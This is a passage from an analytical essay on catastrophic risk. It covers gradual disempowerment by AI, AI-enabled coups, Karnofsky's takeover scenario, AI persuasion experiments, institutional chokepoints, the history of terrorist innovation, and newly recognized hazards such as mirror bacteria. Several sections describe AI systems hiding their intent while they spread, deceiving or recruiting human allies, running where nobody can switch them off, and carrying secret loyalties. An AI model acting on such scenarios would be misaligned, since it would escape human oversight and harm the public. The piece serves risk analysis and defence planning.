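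In the economy, the process would start with wages. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent, so businesses mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. If AI systems came to do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose customers to companies that didn't, so companies would replace people even if their managers would rather not. As wages disappeared, people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Those with investments or state benefits might live comfortably but still lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could not afford food.

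Governments could change in a similar way, even while elections continue. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. One that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to act against the population they come from, but machines doing their jobs might not refuse. If AI systems also wrote and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI system to explain those laws.

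One remedy is for governments to tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved did what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes a gradual loss of control that can't be traced to a single agent or event. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to come late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs.

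*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. The assumption matters because if AI stalled after learning to do half of all jobs, employers and governments would still need people for the other half.

The comparison with oil states is useful, but the evidence is mixed. Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. However, it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its people to run the country. Pensioners are another partial counterexample, because they do little paid work but politicians still court their votes. But the police, soldiers and officials who enforce election results are people too. No government has yet been able to manage without any of its citizens, so we don't know how much power votes would give people if one could.

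### Coups that need very few people

On 3 December 2024 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office, it partly credited the end of martial law to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly.

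In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this obstacle to a coup, even in established democracies. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that an army later buys. A few officials might also keep for themselves an AI system far better than people at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until a coup became possible.

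Replacing staff with obedient machines can make an illegal order much more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order has to pass through 20 officers, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 12 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 15 of them, it rises to 59 per cent. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so one refusal may encourage others, and removing the people most likely to be the first to refuse could have a larger effect than this calculation suggests.

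Such a coup would need machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials, and an army would probably take years to buy and deploy them. Other people would have time to notice, though they might see only ordinary modernisation. A coup by a small group could also turn into a takeover by AI, because few humans would be left to check what the AI systems were doing, and the plotters would have to trust the systems to hand over power after seizing it.

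A coup in one country would not by itself take control away from humanity, but it would come much closer if that country had the world's most advanced AI and a large army, and used them against its neighbours.

### AI systems that acquire money and allies

In a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that AI systems could take over without being much cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He assumed that training the first system able to do a remote worker's job would take 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> a second. The computers used for training could then supply 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The figures rest on a rough forecast for 2036.

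In Karnofsky's scenario, people give AI systems most of their power because it is profitable. Companies give the systems a part in important decisions, and armies let them operate drones. The systems behave well while their numbers grow. They also earn money by trading or inventing things, and recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names so that the systems can run where nobody will switch them off. An AI system could also sign a contract electronically and pay by bank transfer, without a human ally. From a secure base, the systems could develop weapons or prepare to disable other people's equipment.

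Karnofsky thinks that keeping AI rare would not remove the danger. If AI were rare, a great deal of computing power would be available for one escaped system to rent, and its business might look like an ordinary trading firm to outsiders.

The essay deliberately leaves aside why AI systems would want to overthrow humanity, and it assumes that they would cooperate. This assumption matters because 300 million copies are much less dangerous if some of them report the others. Some people expect rival AI systems to keep each other in check, but Karnofsky argues that rivalry won't help if the systems' goals are closer to one another's than to ours. That is true, but it doesn't show that their goals would be closer.

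*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, describes how such a system might gain authority unnoticed. In its scenario, an AI company relies on an AI adviser it doesn't fully understand. Companies that switch off their advisers fall behind, so the advisers stay in use and later persuade people to automate industry and the armed forces. According to the essay, automating the economy would be the hard part, since an AI system that killed everyone too soon would have nobody to keep its power stations running.

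### Control first and killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory made a similar point in its reply to the RAND study, which had looked for ways that AI could kill everyone directly. The group answered that conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. It cited the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's population. An AI system could likewise take control by showing that resistance was hopeless. If it then wanted people dead, it could take as long as it liked and use any method, such as ordering one part of the population to kill another.

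The Rwandan genocide supports the claim that people in power can kill on a huge scale without special technology. In 1994, the government and its militias killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. Controls on pathogens or uranium would not have protected the victims.

The Dutch example is weaker evidence about how easy it is to gain control. By the time of the bombing, the German army had been invading for four days, and it threatened to bomb other cities. The small number of deaths was enough because a large army backed the threat, and an AI system would need something equally frightening. On the other hand, the Dutch got their country back five years later because outside armies defeated Germany, and no such army would exist after a takeover of the whole world.

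### Experiments on persuasion

Both the coup and Karnofsky's scenario become easier if AI can persuade people. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

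The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points on average compared with the control group, and the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters, and the models beat them by 5.9 points.

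The models seem to have won largely by writing more, and faster, than the debaters. Their messages averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Models held to roughly human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

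The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no lasting effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

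Persuading people to give away part of a pound is very different from persuading officers to hand over control of an army. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and donating cost them at most £1. An officer who helps with a coup risks prison, knows the subject well and can consult colleagues. The models' lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues add that identity checks may keep an AI system from reaching its targets.

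But an attacker may need only one official out of many, and an AI system could talk to that official every day for months and offer money as well as arguments. Nobody has tested persuasion under those conditions, and doing so ethically would be hard. The study is better evidence about elections and lobbying, where small shifts in many people's opinions can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI companies could gain influence there by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

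### Chokepoints inside institutions

People who want to guard physical inputs can reply that talk is never enough to rule a country, because a ruler needs soldiers or armed machines to force people who refuse to obey. An AI system also needs chips and electricity, and to operate without people it would need robots and factories to build them. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* said that the essay had conceded this argument, since its AI system can kill people only through things like robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, and humans could stay safe by keeping control of those. The essay's remark about the economy supports the commenter's case, because automating an economy takes years and nobody could do it in secret.

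Institutions have their own chokepoints, where somebody has to approve an action before it takes effect. Payment systems are one example. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank requested 35 transfers, worth nearly $1 billion, from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank blocked 30. The other five, worth $101 million, went through, and most of the $81 million that reached the Philippines was never recovered.

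Company law also offers some protection. In Britain every company must have at least one human director, so an AI system could not own a business there without a person to act for it. Military command offers stronger protection, because an order passes through several people who have a duty to refuse it if it is plainly illegal. Courts can cancel a contract, return stolen property or, as in South Korea, remove a president, but only if other people carry out their judgments.

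These steps could be useful in the same way as the three firms that made the scarce material. An AI system might find thousands of ways to earn money, but a bank that checks who controls an account can interfere with many of them without knowing what the money is for.

### Guards who can be persuaded or replaced

Guarding an institution differs from guarding uranium because an institution depends on people, who can be persuaded. In early 2024, an employee who could make payments for the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues. They were AI-generated fakes, and the criminals behind them persuaded him to send about $25 million.

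Somebody with enough authority can also replace the guards. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist members and filled the building with stormtroopers, so the vote was hardly free, but it gave the dictatorship a legal form that many judges and officials accepted. A government that replaced its officials with AI systems might not even need intimidation, because it could justify the change by saying that the new systems cost less.

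The guards may also see no reason to object when a ministry buys software, a bank automates its loan decisions or a general asks an AI system for advice. Each step may be legal and sensible, and the people who could object may benefit from it. A rule against illegal acts would apply to some coups and most of the fraud in Karnofsky's scenario, but to almost nothing in gradual disempowerment.

The physical controls also depend on the institutional ones, because governments guard the uranium, license the laboratories and decide who must screen DNA orders. Anyone who takes control of a nuclear-armed government gets its weapons and no longer has to get past these controls.

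Kulveit and colleagues suggest making the institutional steps easier to measure by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision and how complicated laws are becoming. They also discuss laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profitable it is to hand a decision to AI, the harder companies will try to get around the rule. A country that kept the limits might also fall behind one that dropped them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

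Coups are easier to guard against, since the plotters eventually have to use or threaten force. Davidson and his co-authors recommend inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties and buying those for critical uses from several independent suppliers. They also want developers to enforce rules against using AI to seize power. A system that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, as long as the plotters could not retrain it. Vitalik Buterin has suggested that people could use their own AI to resist persuasion, which might help the officials who remain.

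Governments could also require that enough people keep the skill and authority to run the army, the payment system and the electricity grid without AI, and hold regular exercises to check that they can. Inspectors could see whether an exercise had worked. But the extra staff would cost money every year, and a finance minister would find them easy to cut when nothing had gone wrong recently.

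## What terrorist attacks show about foreseeing new methods

No attack planned with AI has killed thousands of people, so evidence about how attackers find new methods has to come mostly from attackers who did not use AI. Terrorists are the best-documented example. They study defences and change their plans when a defence works, while governments keep lists of the attacks they expect. Researchers have records of many thousands of attacks since the late 1960s, so they can check how often terrorists did something that nobody had listed.

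### Six tactics

Brian Jenkins, who directed RAND's research on terrorism, reported in *The Future Course of International Terrorism* (1985) that six tactics accounted for 95 per cent of all terrorist incidents: bombings, assassinations, armed assaults, kidnappings, hijackings, and the seizure of buildings with hostages inside. The share of each tactic had stayed about the same for years, except that terrorists seized fewer embassies once governments guarded them better and became more willing to storm seized ones. Later records look similar. In the Global Terrorism Database, which covers more than 180,000 attacks between 1970 and 2017, about half of the attacks involved explosives and about a third involved firearms.

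In a longer paper from the same year, *Future Trends in International Terrorism*, Jenkins (1985) listed terrorists' innovations since the late 1960s, including the car bomb, the suicide vehicle bomb and the hijacking of airliners to make political demands. He considered all of them variations on older tactics. He also looked at plots that terrorists had dropped or failed to carry out, such as a plan to kidnap the Pope, and found mostly familiar tactics. He wrote that real terrorists are "unimaginative dullards" compared with students and business executives who imagine themselves as terrorists and think of far more horrifying schemes.

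*Do the Means Match the Ends* emphasises the variety of attacks instead. Its examples include a shooting at a prison in Mali, the suicide bombing of a hospital in Iraq, a stabbing in Israel and a vehicle attack on a government complex in China. The targets have little in common, but the methods were all familiar. The variety of targets would not have surprised Jenkins, who thought terrorists had an almost unlimited choice of them. The six tactics are also nearly as broad as harm classes. "Bombing" covers both a letter bomb and a lorry full of explosives, and an embassy guard needs to know which to look for.

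The 95 per cent figure counts attacks, not deaths. In Jenkins's data, only 15 to 20 per cent of incidents killed anybody, and fewer than 1 per cent killed ten or more people. A list could therefore cover 95 per cent of incidents and still leave out all the deadliest ones. Jenkins's list does cover most of the deadliest attacks he mentioned, because they were bombings. But one was an arson attack on a crowded Iranian cinema that killed several hundred people, and arson is not one of the six tactics unless it counts as a kind of bombing.

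### Why terrorists keep to methods they know

Guns and explosives are cheap, effective and usually available to terrorists. A group that spends years on an untested weapon risks an accident, an embarrassing failure, or discovery by the police before it has achieved anything. Adam Dolnik compared four groups in his 2007 book *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* and found that groups differ greatly in how much they want to innovate. One of the four, the Greek group 17 November, shot several of its victims over many years with the same pistol, which became a kind of signature.

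A group that meets a strong defence can switch to a weaker target instead of inventing a new method, as some did after airports installed metal detectors. Jenkins thought terrorists would make small changes to get round particular security measures, copy methods that worked and abandon any that failed the first time.

Many groups also didn't want to kill thousands of people. Jenkins (1977), in *Rand's Research on Terrorism*, suggested that terrorists want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", which, along with the technical difficulties, might explain why they had not used chemical or biological weapons. In his 1985 papers he added that mass murder could drive away a group's supporters, provoke a crackdown the group might not survive, and cause quarrels that led a member to betray it. Hoffman, in *The Modern Terrorist Mind-set*, writes that left-wing groups have tended to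 choose their victims carefully to avoid alienating the people they claim to represent.

This makes the record hard to interpret. Help from AI could quickly change how often terrorists kill on a large scale if they rarely did so because they lacked the skill, but it would make less difference if they rarely tried. Jenkins believed both were true and expected some of the restraint to weaken. He noted that religious conflict was pushing some groups towards mass murder, and that real innovation might come from "outsiders" whom nobody yet called terrorists, such as malicious computer hackers.

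### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had few of these inhibitions. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, began with a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 followers in Japan by 1995. He predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. After the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election, he decided to cause the apocalypse himself.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes, largely from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders, some of whom were on death row. Aum had more money than almost any other terrorist group. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, it had more than $1 billion in assets and over 100 tons of chemical ingredients, and employed chemists in a secret production plant. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research on viruses,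 and another senior member was a doctor.

Between 1990 and 1995 the cult repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. It was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges hearing a case against it, and killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, hoping to disrupt police raids it knew were coming. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) gives the toll as 13 dead and 6,252 injured. The cult's larger ambition was to bring on the end of the world, but its chemical attacks killed fewer people than an ordinary car bomb often does.

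Shortages of material explain only part of this. They are probably enough to explain why Aum never came close to having a nuclear bomb, since the cult bought land in Australia to look for uranium. They explain very little about chemical weapons, because Aum bought what it needed.

Controls on physical inputs may have kept Aum Shinrikyo from getting a harmful pathogen. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult decided not to buy dangerous bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because it feared that the police could trace the purchase. It apparently tried to steal some and failed, and it ended up with a strain of anthrax made for vaccines. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, thinks the biological programme most likely failed because it never had a harmful strain. If he is right, the controls worked by deterring the cult from placing an order,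 so no supplier had to refuse one.

But Bleek also thinks the programme would have failed anyway. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would have struggled to grow it, to avoid infecting its own members and to spread it effectively. Its scientists lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people gain by doing a job rather than reading about it. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

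The cult's organisation made all of this worse. The main findings of the Danzig study, which Wittes reprints, include the following:

- The leaders did most of the weapons work themselves. This kept it secret, but it also kept out members with useful skills.
- The cult's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a programme, but put people with poor judgement in charge.
- The police were remarkably lax, yet even the prospect of a raid badly disrupted the work.

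In 1990 the police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, not knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Aum had nearly completed a larger sarin plant by the end of 1994. The plant was designed to make tonnes a year, but it was out of service by the time of the subway attack. The leaders also spent time on science-fiction ideas, including earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame the failures of the chemical and nuclear programmes on such fantasies, on ideological limits, and on leaders who kept changing their minds.

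Nielsen repeats a historian's claim that police found Aum had enough sarin to kill over four million people. Even if that figure is correct, it counts the lethal doses the cult held, and Aum never found a good way to deliver them.

Aum is a single, very odd case, and a better-run group might have done far more damage with the same money. Danzig and colleagues warn against taking comfort from the cult's failures, because it kept trying after each one and eventually killed people. But the case doesn't show that Aum was close to success. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after such fears spread in the United States, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum was active, terrorists had not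 killed thousands of people with any of these weapons.

### The attacks of September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Jenkins had counted more than 1,000 deaths in the ten worst international attacks of the 15 years to 1985 combined.

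His list of tactics included hijacking, but his forecast of the scale of attacks eventually proved too low. In 1985 he expected deaths in the hundreds to remain the upper limit for a single attack unless terrorists used "more exotic weapons", and that forecast held for 16 years. He had even considered the method, writing that terrorists "might resort to aerial suicide attacks" if embassies became too well protected against car bombs, although these would be harder to carry out.

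Many people had thought of using a plane as a weapon before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In December 1994 Algerian militants hijacked an Air France airliner, and French officials believed they meant to crash it or blow it up over Paris. A Tom Clancy novel published that year ends with a pilot flying an airliner into the US Capitol. In 1995 a man under arrest in the Philippines told police about an idea of flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. American air defence planners had designed exercises in which hijackers used an airliner as a weapon, though they assumed the plane would come from abroad. In August 2001 an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, worried about a flight student named Zacarias Moussaoui, told headquarters he was trying to stop somebody from flying a plane into the World Trade Center.

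The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, nevertheless named a failure of imagination among its main findings in 2004. It meant that institutions had failed, because individuals had imagined the attack. The intelligence agencies had not studied how terrorists might use a hijacked plane as a weapon, so they had no list of warning signs. One obvious sign would have been suspected extremists learning to fly large jets. An FBI agent in Phoenix had noticed something like this in July 2001, but his memo didn't reach anyone who connected it with Moussaoui.

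The existing defences were designed for hijackers who wanted hostages to bargain with, as earlier hijackers usually had. Airlines trained crews to cooperate and land the plane safely. Cockpit doors were easy to force. Screening staff let passengers carry small knives, and the authorities worried more about bombs in luggage. In 2001 the aviation regulator did tell airlines that a hijacker who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion would probably prefer a domestic flight, but added that it had no sign of any group thinking that way.

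Defenders in 2001 could not reasonably have predicted which four flights would be hijacked or on what day, but they didn't need to know this to strengthen cockpit doors or change the advice to crews. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened in New York and began fighting the hijackers little more than an hour after the first plane had struck. The hijackers crashed the plane in a field instead of reaching Washington. Those on the other planes had been protected largely by the belief that this was a hijacking of the usual kind.

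The Commission recommended that agencies make imagination a routine part of their work. That is feasible for combinations of familiar tactics, because Jenkins's six tactics make only 15 pairs, which a small team could consider in a week. One pair is hijacking and bombing, but the team would not have learned from it that the plane itself could serve as the bomb. They would also have had to persuade airlines to pay for stronger cockpit doors after a decade without a hijacking in the United States.

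### Six attacks that seemed new

To test foresight, the table lists six attacks that should have been among the hardest to foresee. Each killed at least five people and was either the first or by far the deadliest attack of its kind. The table doesn't include every attack since 1995 that meets these criteria.

| Attack | Harm class known? | Route described in public? | Attack plan expected? | Defence in place? |
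|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1995: nerve agent on the subway, 13 dead | Yes | Yes. Jenkins discussed chemical attacks in enclosed spaces in 1985 | No, though police were about to raid the cult | None at the stations |
| United States, September 2001: airliners flown into buildings, nearly 3,000 dead | Yes | Yes, by Jenkins and in fiction | No | Only against bombs and hostage-taking |
| United States, autumn 2001: anthrax in letters, 5 dead | Yes | Yes. Hoaxers had sent letters that claimed to contain it | No | Antibiotics, but no screening of the post |
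| Mumbai, 2008: teams of gunmen arriving by sea, 166 dead | Yes | Yes. Gunmen had landed in Tel Aviv and seized a hotel in 1975 | Partly. Intelligence agencies had warned of an attack from the sea | One hotel had tightened its security and then relaxed it |
| Nice, 2016: lorry driven into a crowd, 86 dead | Yes | Yes. Al-Qaeda propaganda had urged such attacks since 2010 | No | No barriers able to stop a lorry |
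| Southern Israel, 2023: mass raid across the Gaza border, about 1,200 dead | Yes | Yes. Hamas had published films of its fighters practising | Israeli intelligence had a copy of the plan but doubted that Hamas could carry it out | A fence with sensors and remote-controlled guns, which the attackers disabled |

In all six cases somebody had publicly described the route beforehand, which is evidence against the view that adaptive attackers usually surprise defenders with routes nobody has listed. But after an attack it is easy to find someone who predicted it, because people have described so many attacks that never happened. Jenkins noted in 1985 that terrorists had rarely attacked nuclear reactors and had not broken into computers in any sophisticated way, although both kinds of attack featured in most amateur scenarios. He also cited a poll of 1,346 American opinion leaders. George Gallup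 Jr. concluded from it that a disastrous nuclear incident involving terrorists seemed "the most imminent danger", but no such incident has occurred.

Suppose a government had listed 200 possible routes in 1995, including all six in the table. The other 194 would not have been used in these attacks, and officials able to guard against only 20 routes would still have had to choose which ones. A list long enough to be nearly complete may therefore be too long to act on, unless the routes share steps that defenders can guard together.

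The Israeli case shows that defenders can have an attacker's plan and still not prepare for it. Analysts had the document more than a year before the raid, according to press reports, and some officers took it seriously, but their superiors thought it described what Hamas wanted to do rather than what it could do. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it left a model unmonitored because it had underestimated the model's abilities. In both cases the danger was on a list, but people underestimated capability, which is what AI is most likely to change.

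The anthrax letters show that attackers sometimes start with the skills that Aum lacked. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax for the US Army. He died before a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove he was the sender. If the FBI was right, one man with the pathogen and years of practice killed people with anthrax, which a cult with a billion dollars had failed to do. He may not have wanted to kill many people, so the five deaths are weak evidence of how many he could have killed.

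### What AI would change

Nielsen uses Aum to argue that advanced AI could greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". The Danzig study suggests one way this could happen. Aum had to choose between keeping its work secret and recruiting people with the right skills. A group with an expert AI adviser would not face that choice, because it could get advice on chemistry, biology and engineering without telling another person.

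Replacing members of a plot with an AI system could make the plot much more likely to stay secret. Suppose each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving it away. A plot with ten members stays secret about 60 per cent of the time. If an AI system replaced seven of them, the remaining three would keep the secret about 86 per cent of the time. An AI adviser might also have told Asahara that his anthrax was harmless, if he had been willing to listen. But dissent could be fatal in the cult he ran, and an AI system that tends to agree with its user could have made his judgement worse.

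Advice would not have given Aum hands-on skill, though. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices with mid-2025 models did no better than those with only the internet. Using AI can also expose a plotter, because a company that runs a model can monitor what its users ask and report them. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a rented vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, killing only himself, and police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. No company would see what a plotter asked an open-weight model on their own computer, although the police could still find the records if they seized the computer.

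The Las Vegas bomber used AI to help with one of the oldest tactics on Jenkins's list. Other attackers may also use AI for familiar tactics, because a good adviser has no reason to recommend an untested weapon to someone who can buy a gun. Better planning could first make familiar attacks fail less often and kill more people. Defenders would then need to strengthen existing protections, and a longer list of routes would help them very little. But the few people who want to kill thousands can't do it with a gun, and lack of skill has held them back more than it has other attackers.

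The evidence on motives doesn't apply to an AI system acting on its own. Such a system has no supporters to offend and no comrades who might betray it, and it wouldn't need an audience. It could also search for methods far more patiently than the plotters Jenkins studied, few of whom seem to have searched much. It might still share their preference for reliable methods. If people would shut the system down after one failed attempt, it would have good reason to use a method that had already worked.

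## Catastrophes recognized only recently

The terrorists Jenkins studied mostly used weapons that people already understood. But scientists have occasionally discovered new ways for thousands or even billions of people to die. An analyst in 1975 who listed everything that could devastate the planet would probably have left out asteroids, smoke from burning cities, and bacteria made of mirror-image molecules. These omissions matter because broad classes of harm should be easier to list completely than the routes to them or plans of attack.

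### Asteroid impacts

In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay near Gubbio, Italy, had taken to form. The layer dated from about 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out. His father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring the clay's iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but falls steadily from space in fine dust. With the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they found about 30 times as much iridium in the clay as in the rock on either side.

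In June 1980 Luis Alvarez and three colleagues argued in *Science* that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth. The dust it threw up would have blocked sunlight, killed plants and starved the animals that depended on them. In 1991 geologists identified a matching crater buried under Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula.

Asteroids have been hitting the Earth for more than four billion years, yet for most of human history no one had good evidence of the hazard. In 1956 a palaeontologist proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, but he had no physical evidence. At that time geologists were still arguing about whether a volcano had made the best-known crater in Arizona.

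Astronomers have listed nearly all the large asteroids that come near the Earth, but they could start only after somebody had recognized the danger. By 2011 NASA estimated that it had found more than 90 per cent of those at least a kilometre wide. Astronomers estimate how many remain partly from how often their surveys find an asteroid that is already in the catalogue, much as one can estimate how many mistakes two proofreaders missed from how many they both found.

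### Nuclear winter

The research on asteroids helped scientists recognize that smoke from a nuclear war might darken the sky, as dust from an impact could. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that burning forests, cities and oil would produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated that temperatures in the middle of continents could fall to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. Some of the five had earlier studied a dust storm on Mars that cooled the planet's surface.

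By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 warheads between them, so a nuclear winter had been possible for about 20 years before anyone named it. Governments had studied blast, radiation and fallout in detail. A 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences covered worldwide effects, including dust and damage to the ozone layer, but not smoke. Physicists knew that cities burn and that smoke blocks light, but nobody had worked out how that smoke would affect the climate.

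Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model and found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, the smoke stayed fairly low and cooled only the region, although Sagan had warned of wider effects.

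More recent studies also conflict. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. A 2018 Los Alamos National Laboratory study of a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, found that too little soot would rise high enough to change the climate much. The answer depends on how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would go, and nobody can test either at full scale.

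### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they don't fit the same partner molecules, just as a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but can't get energy from it, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units.

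A *mirror bacterium* would be a bacterium in which all these molecules were reversed. As far as anyone knows, none exists. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that such an organism might be extremely dangerous. They also published a 299-page technical report with their evidence. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Think Global Health.

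Their main concern is that immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. One important defence cuts a bacterium's proteins into pieces and shows them to other immune cells, which then help the body make antibodies. Experiments show that mirror-image proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibody production.

Ordinary bacteria get into the body all the time through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system removes them. Adamala and colleagues fear that the immune system might fail to remove mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Most disease-causing bacteria need special adaptations to infect a particular host, but a mirror bacterium might not, because the host's defences would hardly detect it. It might therefore infect many kinds of animals and plants, including crops.

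Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the tiny creatures that eat bacteria might not be able to eat it. The paper could not rule out that it would spread around the world and cause deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Mirror-image antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat all the infected plants and wild animals.

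### How its would-be makers changed their minds

Some scientists once thought mirror life would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis promoted it in their book *Regenesis* as a self-contained system that would not interact with other life. It looked attractive for industry because natural viruses could not infect it and natural enzymes could not break it down. Church was later among the scientists who wrote the 2024 warning, and the same properties worried them. If a mirror organism escaped, there might be nothing to stop it, because other life couldn't attack it.

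In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Recipients of the grant later signed the warning about mirror bacteria. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had both hoped to help create mirror life, but now argue that nobody should create it. Most of the people who wrote the warning had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

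A University of Minnesota researcher describes making the same change in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She had been working on one part of the problem and was not equipped to judge what a mirror organism might do to ecosystems or human health. Although she also worked separately on the safety of new biological technologies, she did not see the danger until other people presented the evidence. She thinks scientists were lucky to catch the problem in time, because no mechanism existed to warn her team about risks outside its expertise.

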